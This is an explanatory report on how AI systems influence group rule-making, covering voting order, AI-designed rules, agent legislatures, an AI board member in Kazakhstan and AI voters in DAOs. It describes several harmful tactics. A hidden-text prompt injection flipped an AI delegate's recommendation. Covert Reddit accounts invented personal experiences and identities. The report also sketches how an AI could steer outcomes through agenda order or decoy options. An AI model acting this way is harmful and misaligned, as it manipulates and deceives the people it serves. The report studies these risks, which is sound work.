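Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses AI to write several statements that together represent the group. *Habermolt* describes this approach as a theoretical foundation for this kind of work because it guarantees proportional representation. Suppose five statements represent 100 residents, so each stands for 20 people. The guarantee means, roughly, that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level when each of them has been assigned a statement they rate below that level. If 60 residents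 favour need, 20 favour headcount and 20 favour equal shares, all three views should appear among the five statements, whereas a single consensus statement might mention only need.

The guarantee depends on the AI correctly predicting how people would rate statements they haven't seen, as the Habermas Machine does, and finding the statement that would satisfy an overlooked group. If it doesn't generate that statement, or wrongly predicts who would like it, the group may go unrepresented even though the method appears to have worked.

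| | Habermas Machine | Polis | Generative social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the statements | AI | Participants | AI |
| Result | One statement | A map of opinion groups | Several statements |
| Where disagreement appears | Only in the text, if the AI includes it | Between groups of voters | Between statements |
| Main opening for steering | Drafting and predicted rankings | Grouping people and choosing which statements they see | Drafting and predicted ratings |

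Neither Polis nor generative social choice decides which sharing rule the cooperative should adopt. Residents who receive five statements still have to argue about them and vote. That takes longer than approving one agreed text, but the 20 people who favour equal shares can see that the others know their preference, and anyone who proposes the need rule has to explain why the cooperative should adopt it.

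## What changes when the group is choosing rules?

If the cooperative's residents receive five statements, someone still has to decide which become options on the ballot and how the vote will run. An AI that makes those decisions sets the agenda. It can also design a rule, and people have voted for AI-designed rules in experiments. In other experiments, AI agents wrote laws and voted on them among themselves, but these experiments are better evidence of how an AI member might vote than of how people would respond to it.

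### The order of the votes

When the housing committee compared its three sharing rules, the order of the votes decided the winner because the members' preferences formed a cycle. The simplest cycle needs only three members and three rules. The first member ranks the rules A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. In votes between two rules, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 2–1, so the winner depends on the order of the votes.

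| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The rule left out of the first vote always wins. An AI that sets the voting order can therefore get any of the three rules adopted if it knows how members rank them. It would know this if it had interviewed the members or read their written opinions.

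Members who look ahead can vote tactically. When A faces B first, the first member can see that C, their last choice, will beat A in the final, so they vote for B instead, and B beats C in the final. If all three members reason like this, the three orders in the table produce B, C and A. Whoever sets the order can still choose the winner, but needs a different order than if everyone voted for their real preference.

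Without a cycle, one of the three rules beats both others and wins whatever the order of the votes. If three members ranked three rules at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, about 6%, would form a cycle. Real preferences aren't random, so the figure could be higher or lower. An AI that drafts the options can also create a cycle. If only A and B are available, A wins. An AI that favours B could draft a rule C that beats A but loses to B, then put C against A first so that B wins the final vote.

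The order of speaking may matter too. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI delegates discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities. The agreed budget was closer to the preferences of delegates that spoke later, and of those instructed to write long messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Delegates based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that rules about communication and sequence can change what AI agents decide as a group, even if their preferences and payoffs stay the same.

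### One offer, take it or leave it

An agenda setter who can put a single offer to the vote doesn't need a cycle. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had three copies of a language model represent three groups, each with instructions to earn as much as possible for its own group. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only plan that would go to a vote, and all three voted. If the vote failed, everyone received a fallback payment. One game had these payoffs:

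| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The vote had to be unanimous, so the requesting party's veto of Plan 2 left everyone with the fallback. Plans 1 and 4 would have left all three better off, but neither was put to a vote. A record of the votes alone would make the requesting party look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a plan that everyone had reason to accept. Majority voting would have adopted Plan 2 at that party's expense, whatever the order of votes, because Plan 2 beats each of the others 2–1.

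This game was typical. Two of the four plans in every game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. The proposer offered one in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed another copy of the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, that copy offered one 31 times. The voters accepted every offer that benefited everyone, and the requesting party vetoed every offer that would have lowered its score.

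Unanimity therefore protected each group from a loss, but the proposer still controlled how much each group could gain. The proposer used this control badly, making offers that were bound to fail and earned it nothing extra. A more capable proposer would offer Plan 4, which gives its own group six points more than Plan 1 and still gives the others a reason to vote yes. This influence would be harder to notice because the vote would be unanimous.

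The voting rule made a large difference to which offers passed in Ali's earlier games with GPT-4.1. When the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, and all 15 came at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone.

### How the ballot presents the options

The order and wording of the options on a ballot may also affect the vote. Recent evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote with tokens, usually in proportion to how many they hold. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from 2020 to 2023. A proposal's author writes the options and chooses their order. The author can also vote, and by default everyone can see that vote.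 The table compares each option's share of the voting power with that of otherwise similar options.

| Feature of the option | Difference in share of votes |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 points higher |
| It approves the proposal | 27.1 points higher |
| It comes first in the list | 7.7 points higher |

Raw averages greatly overstate the effect of an option's position. The first option received 70% of the voting power on average, but proposal authors who voted chose the first option 73% of the time, and options that approved the proposal usually came first. The result on wording concerns only whether an option approved or rejected the proposal, since Balietti and colleagues did not compare different phrasings of the same option. When they looked only at proposals whose author had voted, the advantage of approving options shrank to 7.7 points.

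Part of the author's advantage comes from authors voting with their own tokens. In proposals where others also voted, excluding the author's tokens reduced the advantage from 45.6 to 29.7 points. Authors may have tested their ideas in a forum and proposed only what was already popular, so the remaining advantage doesn't prove that voters followed them. Public elections that set the order of candidates by lottery provide stronger evidence on the effect of position. Balietti and colleagues cite studies of such elections and work showing that order matters most when voters know little about the contest.

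The DAO figures suggest that if an AI drafts the cooperative's ballot, members should worry more about a visible recommendation than about which rule is listed first. Nobody has tested this with an AI author.

AI voters can also be sensitive to order. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 a list of 24 projects competing for 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. They simulated 180 voters at a time to match the number of students in an earlier experiment. They varied the projects' positions and ID numbers to distinguish a preference for early items from a preference for particular numbers. Both the order of presentation and the voting method, such as ranking five projects or distributing ten points, influenced the result. Describing an individual student's preferences to the model reduced some of its biases.

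Both models date from 2023, so the size of the effect in current models is unclear. *Generative AI voting* (2026) concludes that fair collective choice is resilient to the biases and inconsistencies of AI voters. But delegates that run on the same model may all lean towards the option in the same position on the list, which would matter more when only one rule can win than in a budget vote with several winners.

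### A rule designed to win votes

An AI can invent rules as well as arrange other people's options. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to invent a money-sharing rule that people would vote for. In each round of their game, one player in a group of four received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to pay into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule determined how to divide it.

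The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones. The first divides the fund equally, the second returns 1.6 coins for each coin a player paid in, and the third divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed. Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows how each rule divides it, and the last column gives the percentage of votes the AI's rule won against each familiar rule, across all the endowments tested.

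| Rule | Richest player receives | Each other player receives | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66% |
| By amount contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 | 61% |
| By fraction contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 | 55% |

Dividing the returns according to the fraction of their coins each player contributed favours poorer players, but it can discourage the richest from contributing. In the example, the richest player ends the round with 8.9 coins but would have kept 10 by contributing nothing. In an earlier experiment, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others had less.

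To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. They then adjusted the AI's rule over many simulated games to win as many of these artificial players' votes as possible. The resulting rule resembled dividing the money according to the fraction of their coins each player contributed, except that players who contributed less than about half got almost nothing back.

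New players tried the AI's rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. Each rule's chance of being used matched its share of the votes, so if three of the four players chose the AI's rule, it had a 75% chance. When inequality was greatest, the AI's rule did no better than dividing the money according to the fraction each player contributed. But it won 62% of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they received.

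This experiment is close to a real choice of rules because the winning rule affected players' earnings, though only for four rounds. However, the AI's influence came from adding an option to the ballot. It wasn't a member of the group and couldn't argue or vote, and players did not know which referee was human. The vote shares therefore measure how popular that option was, not whether an AI member could have persuaded the group to adopt it.

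An AI trained to win votes might favour the three poorer players in a group of four at the expense of the richest. Koster and colleagues saw this when they trained another version of their AI on artificial players who only maximised their own earnings. Its rule paid the poorer players most of the fund, so the richest stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. The original AI's rule beat this one with 57% of the vote.

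In this game, the minority could protect itself by withholding money. A minority in a cooperative whose members must pay into the common fund could not do this, so a rule that exploited it might remain popular. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective.

### A simpler rule that people preferred

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers later gave an AI a harder problem, managing a common pool that could run out. A manager gave resources from the pool to four players, who chose how much to return, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. Equal allocation usually led to the pool's collapse. Allocation in proportion to past returns kept 60% of games going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four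 players still active, because anyone who received nothing had nothing to return.

The AI produced a total surplus about 150% larger than the best of these simple policies did. It typically excluded players who returned nothing for a few rounds, then made them a generous offer. The researchers used what they learned from it to write a rule that people could understand. When the pool holds R of a maximum 200 units, the manager divides a fraction (R/200)²² of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. The equally divided part is about 10% at 180 units, 32% at 190 and 100% at 200.

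A retrained AI produced a somewhat larger surplus than this rule, but the rule distributed the surplus more equally. Players also considered the rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. But they had read an explanation of how the rule worked, while players under the AI were told only that it aimed to earn everyone as much as possible, so their ratings may reflect the explanation more than the rule. Each player rated only the manager they had experienced, in a questionnaire, and nobody voted between the two.

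A group can also vote on whether an AI should decide at all. The University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots* describes an experiment in which more than 200 people in Britain and Germany chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute earnings between two people. Over 60% chose the algorithm, yet participants viewed the decisions made by humans more favourably. Support for giving an AI authority is therefore a poor predictor of satisfaction with its decisions.

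### AI agents that write their own laws

Groups made up only of AI agents have also written their own rules. In GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation from Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. After each catch, they discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote. Software checks each law and shows voters a preview of its effects. Laws that win a majority stay in force and can limit catches, transfer money or expel a member.

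When fish were plentiful, no one starved in 75% of runs where groups could make laws, compared with 52.5% of runs where they couldn't. That difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, making laws hardly helped. Of all proposed laws, 17% would have expelled a named agent, but only 1.6% of those passed.

To find out why, Rehm took a law from one run and asked agents to vote on versions that differed in when the expulsion would happen and what the ballot showed.

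| What the ballot showed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Immediate expulsion of a named agent | 8% |
| Immediate expulsion of one unnamed agent | 15% |
| Later expulsion, with a note naming the agent | 33% |
| Later expulsion, with no effects previewed | 55% |

The second row comes from a follow-up experiment, where the results for the first and last rows were almost unchanged. Two thirds of the agents who were given a summary of the law and voted on the last version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so agents hadn't simply overlooked it. Showing agents the full program lowered support for both the first and last versions but left a large gap between them.

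In the housing committee, "Projects that miss the reporting deadline lose their funding" may similarly win more support than "The youth club loses its funding", even if everyone suspects that the club will miss the deadline. Voting on a general rule before anyone knows whom it will affect can be fairer, because members can't easily protect themselves. In Rehm's experiment, agents supported their own expulsion as often as another agent's when the ballot didn't reveal who would be expelled. But an AI that drafts the ballot could also use general wording to hide whom the rule will predictably harm.

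An agent's instructions mattered even more than the ballot. In a separate test under extreme scarcity, 34% of agents accepted their own expulsion. This rose to 91% when they were given a note saying they had a duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when the note said to act in their own interest. An AI's vote on a rule may therefore reflect one line of its instructions more than the merits of the rule.

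### Choosing whether to have sanctions

In each of 15 rounds, the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* chose between a group with sanctions (punishments and rewards) and one without, but they couldn't write laws. Seven copies of a model played together. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to its group's common fund. The human figures below come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, and the one for choosing sanctions covers only the final rounds.

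| Participants | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |

*Corrupted by Reasoning* concludes that models trained to reason step by step often fail to sustain cooperation. The comparison between model families supports this, but o3-mini's average contribution rose when it reasoned more. Extended reasoning also helped in Rehm's fishery when food was scarce: nobody starved in 27.5% of runs, up from 2.5%. Reasoning ability alone therefore does not reliably predict whether an AI member will support rules that help the group.

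The table also shows that two groups can choose the same institution and use it differently. Llama and GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions almost every time but hardly punished anyone, while people punished more often than they rewarded. An AI member might vote for sanctions expecting members to use them to reward, and the people in its group might then use them to punish.

Agents may also fail to use the powers a rule gives them. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents running on one model could elect a new manager but never did in 27 elections. Groups of agents running on different models changed managers only 8.3% of the time.

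### Why people may respond differently

These simulations can show how AI members might propose, frame and vote on rules, but because no people took part, they can't show whether people would follow an AI's lead, resent it or obey the rule afterwards. Direct comparisons with people also give reasons to doubt that the agents behave as people would. In the experiments that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used as a benchmark, the possibility of punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. It didn't raise contributions among the small language models tested, which tended to punish higher contributors more.

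People and agents can also react in opposite ways to the same information. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes one such case. Simulated discussions may also differ from human ones. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), group conversations generated by language models took courses that never appeared in the human data. Some simulations have no discussion. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents could add, change or repeal articles of their own constitution, but they voted immediately, without debate.

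Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI joined a human group that voted on binding rules. Of the three closest studies, Mutzner and colleagues' contribution game and Møller and colleagues' flood game had fixed rules. In the third, by Koster and colleagues, players voted on a rule that would apply to them, but none of the voters was an AI.

A game in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, could be adapted to measure how an AI participant influences the rules a group chooses. Five agents vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 tokens and on how severe punishments should be, then play under the rules the majority chose. Researchers could replace four of the agents with people and compare the rules these groups adopt with those adopted by groups of five people.

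## What has happened where AI was given a seat, a vote or a voice?

A few organisations have let AI systems take part in real decisions. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has put one on its board, and AI agents have voted in the online organisations known as DAOs. Researchers have also secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit. The records show what each AI could do and some of what it did, but none includes a comparison that would show whether the AI changed a group's decision. The best comparison outside the laboratory is a randomised experiment on individuals, in which eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed their opinions.

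### An AI on the board of a state fund

On 26 September 2025, the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a fund it wholly owns. The fund holds some of the country's largest companies in oil and gas, mining, transport and energy. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses the board's decisions since 2008 and the fund's other documents.

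Later documents describe SKAI's role more cautiously. The fund owns Kazakhstan's national railway company, whose draft Hong Kong listing document has a section called *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*. That section describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and the quality of decisions, and does not mention a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* includes SKAI among the board's eight members but not among its four independent directors, who are all people. A 2026 notice from the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE), *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, also gives a total of eight, which is correct only if SKAI is included.

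The legality of the appointment is also doubtful. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), the law firm Unicase points out that under Kazakh company law only a natural person can be a director. The fund replied to a shareholders' association by citing a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Unicase answers that this law determines who elects the directors but not who is eligible to be one.

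The firm's main worry is that someone could challenge the board's decisions in court. Kazakh directors are not allowed to delegate their work, but people have to upload SKAI's documents and would have to sign any written ballot for it. A court might regard this as delegation. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum, the minimum participation that makes a vote valid. These questions matter in practice because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by written ballot. A shareholder can challenge an improper decision, and so can a director who voted against it or did not take part. The only shareholder appointed SKAI and has little reason to object, so a challenge would more likely come from a director. Unicase advises investors to ask for a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in.

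SKAI therefore has a vote by the fund's own account, but nobody has established that the vote is legally valid.

### What SKAI has done

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. The board decides by simple majority. The report lists attendance but not how any member voted, and there is no public record of a vote by SKAI.

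*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), an account of SKAI's first meeting from the Kazakh prime minister's office, does not mention a vote either. SKAI's recorded contribution was to report that purchases from Kazakh producers had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and to forecast that the fund would beat its annual target by a wide margin.

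Supplying figures is a form of influence, because whoever supplies them also chooses which to stress. The same account shows that the number of producers with contracts fell from 516 to 497, so more money went to fewer firms. A director who heard only about the 75% growth might conclude that the policy was going well and not ask which firms had lost their contracts. One of the figures also looks wrong. The account gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, which is possible only if some contracts covered several producers. Any mistake could have come from SKAI, its data or whoever wrote the account.

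After the discussion, the fund's managers were instructed to increase their support for Kazakh producers. SKAI probably didn't cause this. According to the account, the prime minister, who chairs the board, had reminded members of earlier directives on the subject before SKAI gave its figures.

SKAI's vote, if valid, could rarely decide anything. From its election until 20 December, the board had six other members, so if everyone voted, SKAI could change the result only when the others split 3–3. With a seventh person on the board, it could turn a 4–3 majority into a 4–4 tie. Such close votes seem unlikely because the same shareholder chose all the members. But SKAI's information and recommendations could affect every decision, including unanimous ones.

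A company can get that kind of advice without giving an AI a vote. Unicase cites International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, which created an "AI Observer" post on its board. The observer follows discussions live, offers data and proposes solutions. This avoids the legal problems of SKAI's vote, but the AI can still influence what directors know and which options they consider.

Samruk-Kazyna plans to go further, and its *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board* sets a target of involving AI in 70% of management decisions within two years. The target does not distinguish between an AI that summarises a file and one that recommends what to do, so the fund could meet it without AI having much influence.

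### AI voters in DAOs

DAOs offer more data than a company board because they publish their votes. They also have a practical reason to use AI voters, since turnout is often below 10%. An AI delegate could read every proposal and vote on behalf of members who don't have time.

The largest known attempt is Event Horizon, a platform that held voting power on loan from Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a blockchain network. According to the blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Event Horizon received its original grant to get more people voting. It aimed for 2,625 participants but attracted only 10 to 15 voters per proposal. It then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal. At its peak it had more than 200 agents and had processed over $204 million in delegated votes.

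Members of the DAO formally challenged the switch because they had not authorised it. The loan of voting power expired around September 2025, and the DAO did not renew it. These details are second-hand. The blog post cites a May 2025 discussion on Arbitrum's forum, which may support the earlier figures but is too early to be evidence of what happened in September.

If the account is right, the agents' influence was undue in that it was unauthorised, whether or not it changed any result. The figures can't show that it changed one. The $204 million may count the same tokens again each time the agents voted with them. The number of agents is even weaker evidence, because voting power in a DAO usually depends on tokens held. Ninety agents that share a fixed number of tokens have no more voting power than one agent holding them all. In the housing cooperative, by contrast, each resident has one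 vote, so ninety residents' delegates would have ninety votes.

Extra AI votes can matter even when they don't change which side is ahead. If a vote needs a quorum, agents can make it valid by taking part. They can also make a decision look more widely supported than it is. For example, someone who read that participation rose from about 12 voters to 85 would see this as a success if they didn't know the new voters were AI agents.

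Several other companies that made tools for DAOs closed in the same period, including x23.ai, which used AI to summarise proposals. According to the blog post, they closed mostly because they lacked income, so the closures are not evidence that AI advice led members to make bad decisions.

### Agreement with past votes

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, software gathered the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes over time, similar earlier proposals and market data. The model, GPT-4o-mini, had to choose the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth and explain why. The researchers compared its choice with the DAO's actual decision.

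The AI chose the winning option 92.5% of the time. The table shows how much this depended on the type of proposal. In a contested vote, the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power.

| Type of proposal | Number | AI agreed with result | People agreed with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, proposes a change | 2,553 | 99% | 94% |
| Two options, no change proposed | 398 | 64% | 61% |
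| Several options, proposes a change | 360 | 89% | 83% |
| Several options, no change proposed | 71 | 36% | 42% |
| Contested votes of all types | 156 | 54% | – |

Three quarters of the proposals were in the first row, where the AI's choice nearly always matched the result. In the contested votes, it did little better than guessing. It picked the winner in 58% of the 118 that had two options, and the margin over 50% could be due to chance.

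Capponi and colleagues also report that the AI agreed with the results more often than the average human voter, who did so 76.6% of the time. But this gap depends on how they average the human votes. The four main rows of the table imply a human figure of about 88%, and when the researchers weighted votes by tokens, the AI scored 91.2% and people 90.8%. Agreement is also an odd standard for a voter, because members who oppose a popular proposal on principle should vote against it, and doing so lowers the human figure.

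In a second version of the test, the AI had only the information available when the proposal appeared, without the discussion or any votes. Its choices still matched 91.7% of the results, so it was not simply copying the running tally. Its choice differed between the two versions in only 134 cases. The AI predicted the results well, but these proposals and their results were public, so its training data may have included some of them.

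None of this measures influence. The DAOs had already decided, so the AI could not have influenced the results, however often it agreed with them. Agreement would not measure influence in a live vote either. Suppose two AI members of the housing committee each end up on the winning side in nine votes out of ten. One waits to see which side is ahead and joins it, so it changes no decisions. The other speaks first and changes four decisions by winning over one person in each of four votes that would have gone 3–2 against it. An AI that keeps losing votes may also have influence if the majority amends a rule to answer its objections.

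In the median DAO proposal, the winning option had 99% of the voting power. To reverse that result, an AI with additional tokens would need almost as many as everyone else had used, compared with just over a fifth as many for a 60–40 result. Contested votes are therefore the ones that an AI delegate could plausibly swing. The simulated AI backed a losing option in about 71 of the 156 contested votes, a far higher rate than across all proposals. How many of those it would have reversed depends on how many tokens it held and how other members reacted to its vote.

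In these contested votes, the AI tended to side with the larger number of people rather than the larger number of tokens. On average, 67% of voters had made the same choice as the AI, but they held only 45% of the voting power. A DAO that gave such an agent a large block of tokens might therefore shift power from big holders to small ones. This reading is tentative because the winning options in this set averaged only 37% of the voting power, which is low for votes that mostly had two options. There may have been many abstentions or some errors in the data.

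Capponi and colleagues also looked at token prices after each vote. Prices rose after about half of the decisions the AI would have made, about as often as after the DAOs' actual decisions. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI's choices made economic sense. But the two figures were bound to be close because the AI and the DAOs chose the same option more than nine times in ten, and neither figure is much better than chance.

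### A delegate that changed its recommendation

People may write new proposals to exploit a live delegate, a problem that does not arise with old proposals. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist tested this on shareholder votes. The researcher described their views on corporate governance to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked how to vote on a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons the researcher would have given.

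The researcher then added a message to the proposal in characters that a person can't see but a language model can read. The message falsely claimed that large investors and both main firms that advise shareholders supported the proposal, and told the AI to vote for it. The delegate now recommended voting yes.

Only the hidden message differed between the two versions, so the comparison isolates its effect. But it shows the proposal's author influencing the delegate, not the delegate influencing a group. This matters for the choice of rules because, if many members use delegates, whoever drafts a rule can not only choose its wording but also add text that sways the delegates without persuading the people who read it.

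A second test used more transparent methods. The researcher gave Claude Sonnet 4 the principles of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two advisory firms, and asked it about 35 real proposals. With a good prompt, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed the agreement rate. A high rate may therefore depend on who wrote the prompt and how long they spent adjusting it.

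This version was harder to mislead than one without ISS's principles. But it still reversed its advice on a proposal that Disney publish figures on its diversity programmes after the researcher added a visible section claiming that big investors considered the subject a priority.

These demonstrations don't report how often each attack fails. The researcher notes that advanced models often detect hidden text and refuse to follow it, and that an extra section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal. Both models are also older than today's best. The stakes are still high, since JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisers with an AI system for voting on behalf of clients with $7 trillion in assets. Some research suggests that a recommendation from the proxy adviser ISS can swing a shareholder vote by 20 percentage points, but no such estimate exists yet for an AI adviser.

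A delegate that reads every proposal may represent a member better than not voting would, even if someone can occasionally trick it. But a sentence that tricks one delegate may trick every delegate running on the same model, whereas a person who falls for a misleading proposal casts only one bad vote. As with delegates that share a default, a small block of identical votes could then decide the outcome.

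### Covert commenters on Reddit

The AI in all the cases above was at least nominally declared. But between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undeclared AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind.

The AI wrote sixteen replies to each post. A language model compared them and picked the most promising one, which the software published after a random delay. Some replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Others drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the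 accounts and called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The researchers' draft paper was taken offline.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the tactics in each of the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93% |
| Cites an outside source, such as a study or law | 75% |
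| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 73% |
| Claims personal experience | 65% |
| Refers to the poster's identity, such as their politics or age | 46% |
| Claims an identity of its own | 43% |

The most troubling figures concern claims of personal experience and identity, because an AI has no life to draw on. One comment, arguing about ordinary people's political judgment, said "I work in tech" and told a story about construction workers the writer claimed to have met. Other accounts claimed professional expertise or past trauma. Committee members might accept such a claim as evidence. If they knew the speaker was an AI, they could reject the claim at once, but they would still have to check a false statistic.

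Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts relied on authority far more than people on the forum do. They may be right, but the human figures come from separate studies of other comments. A fairer comparison, which they name as a priority, would apply the same labels to human replies in the same discussions. The archive of released comments also doesn't show which model wrote each comment or which comments used personal information, so it can't be used to tell whether profiling a user changed the tactics.

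The analysis describes how the AI argued, not whether it persuaded anyone. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so the accounts persuaded some posters, at least in their own judgment. A delta is better evidence than SKAI's attendance record because it identifies the comment that changed the poster's mind. But posters read many replies and may have been ready to change their minds after the human ones. They had also asked for counterarguments, which most committee members have not done. The forum made no joint decision, so even a large effect on posters would show influence on opinions, not on group decisions.

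### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of covert persuasion on people who had not asked for an argument. For eight weeks, some participants used an ordinary chatbot, while others, chosen at random, used one instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. At the end, some users of the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their view.

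The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

To see the difference in the cooperative's vote, suppose the residents' views of the need rule follow a bell curve and 45% of them are favourable enough to vote for it. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations in the rule's favour would raise support to about 46% and the rule's chance of passing among 101 voters from 16% to 23%. A shift of 0.36 would raise support to 59% and the chance of passing to 97%. The calculation assumes that the AI pushes every resident in the same direction. In the experiment it opposed whatever each person already believed, so many of the shifts would have cancelled out in a vote.

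The covert chatbot may have had little effect because it rarely had a natural chance to argue. The experiment varied secrecy and the amount of argument together, so it can't show that hidden persuasion is weak in itself. On r/ChangeMyView, the AI accounts could argue directly about the subject without revealing that they were AI, because everyone had come to discuss it. An undeclared AI in a meeting about the sharing rule could do the same.

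## How can undue influence be detected?

SKAI's attendance record and the DAO votes show what an AI did in a group, but not what the group would have decided without it. Detecting undue influence requires measuring how much the AI changed the decision, then judging whether that change was acceptable. Comparing groups is the most reliable way to measure influence, but it often takes hundreds of them. One committee's records can show that an AI cast the deciding vote or supplied the wording of a rule, but they rarely prove that it steered the members. Undeclared AIs are also hard to spot, because both people and detection software make many mistakes.

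### What makes influence undue?

Influence can be undue because members don't know about it, because they never authorised it, because it pushes in a direction they would reject, or because it carries more weight than the AI's reasons deserve. Each of these can happen without the others, as imagined cases from the housing committee show.

| What the AI does | Disclosed | Authorised | Direction acceptable | In proportion to its reasons |
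|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members admit an AI without knowing which participant it is, and it corrects a false figure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A declared AI, invited only to take notes, proposes a definition that everyone likes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invited AI argues well for the headcount rule, but its developer has told it to do so in every cooperative | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An invited AI repeats a weak argument until tired members accept a rule they don't mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

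A simpler view is that influence is wrong when it is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's influential definition of manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The entry's objection is that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, even though they are hard to miss. A group that only required disclosure would have no grounds to object to an AI that was openly identified as one but nagged its members.

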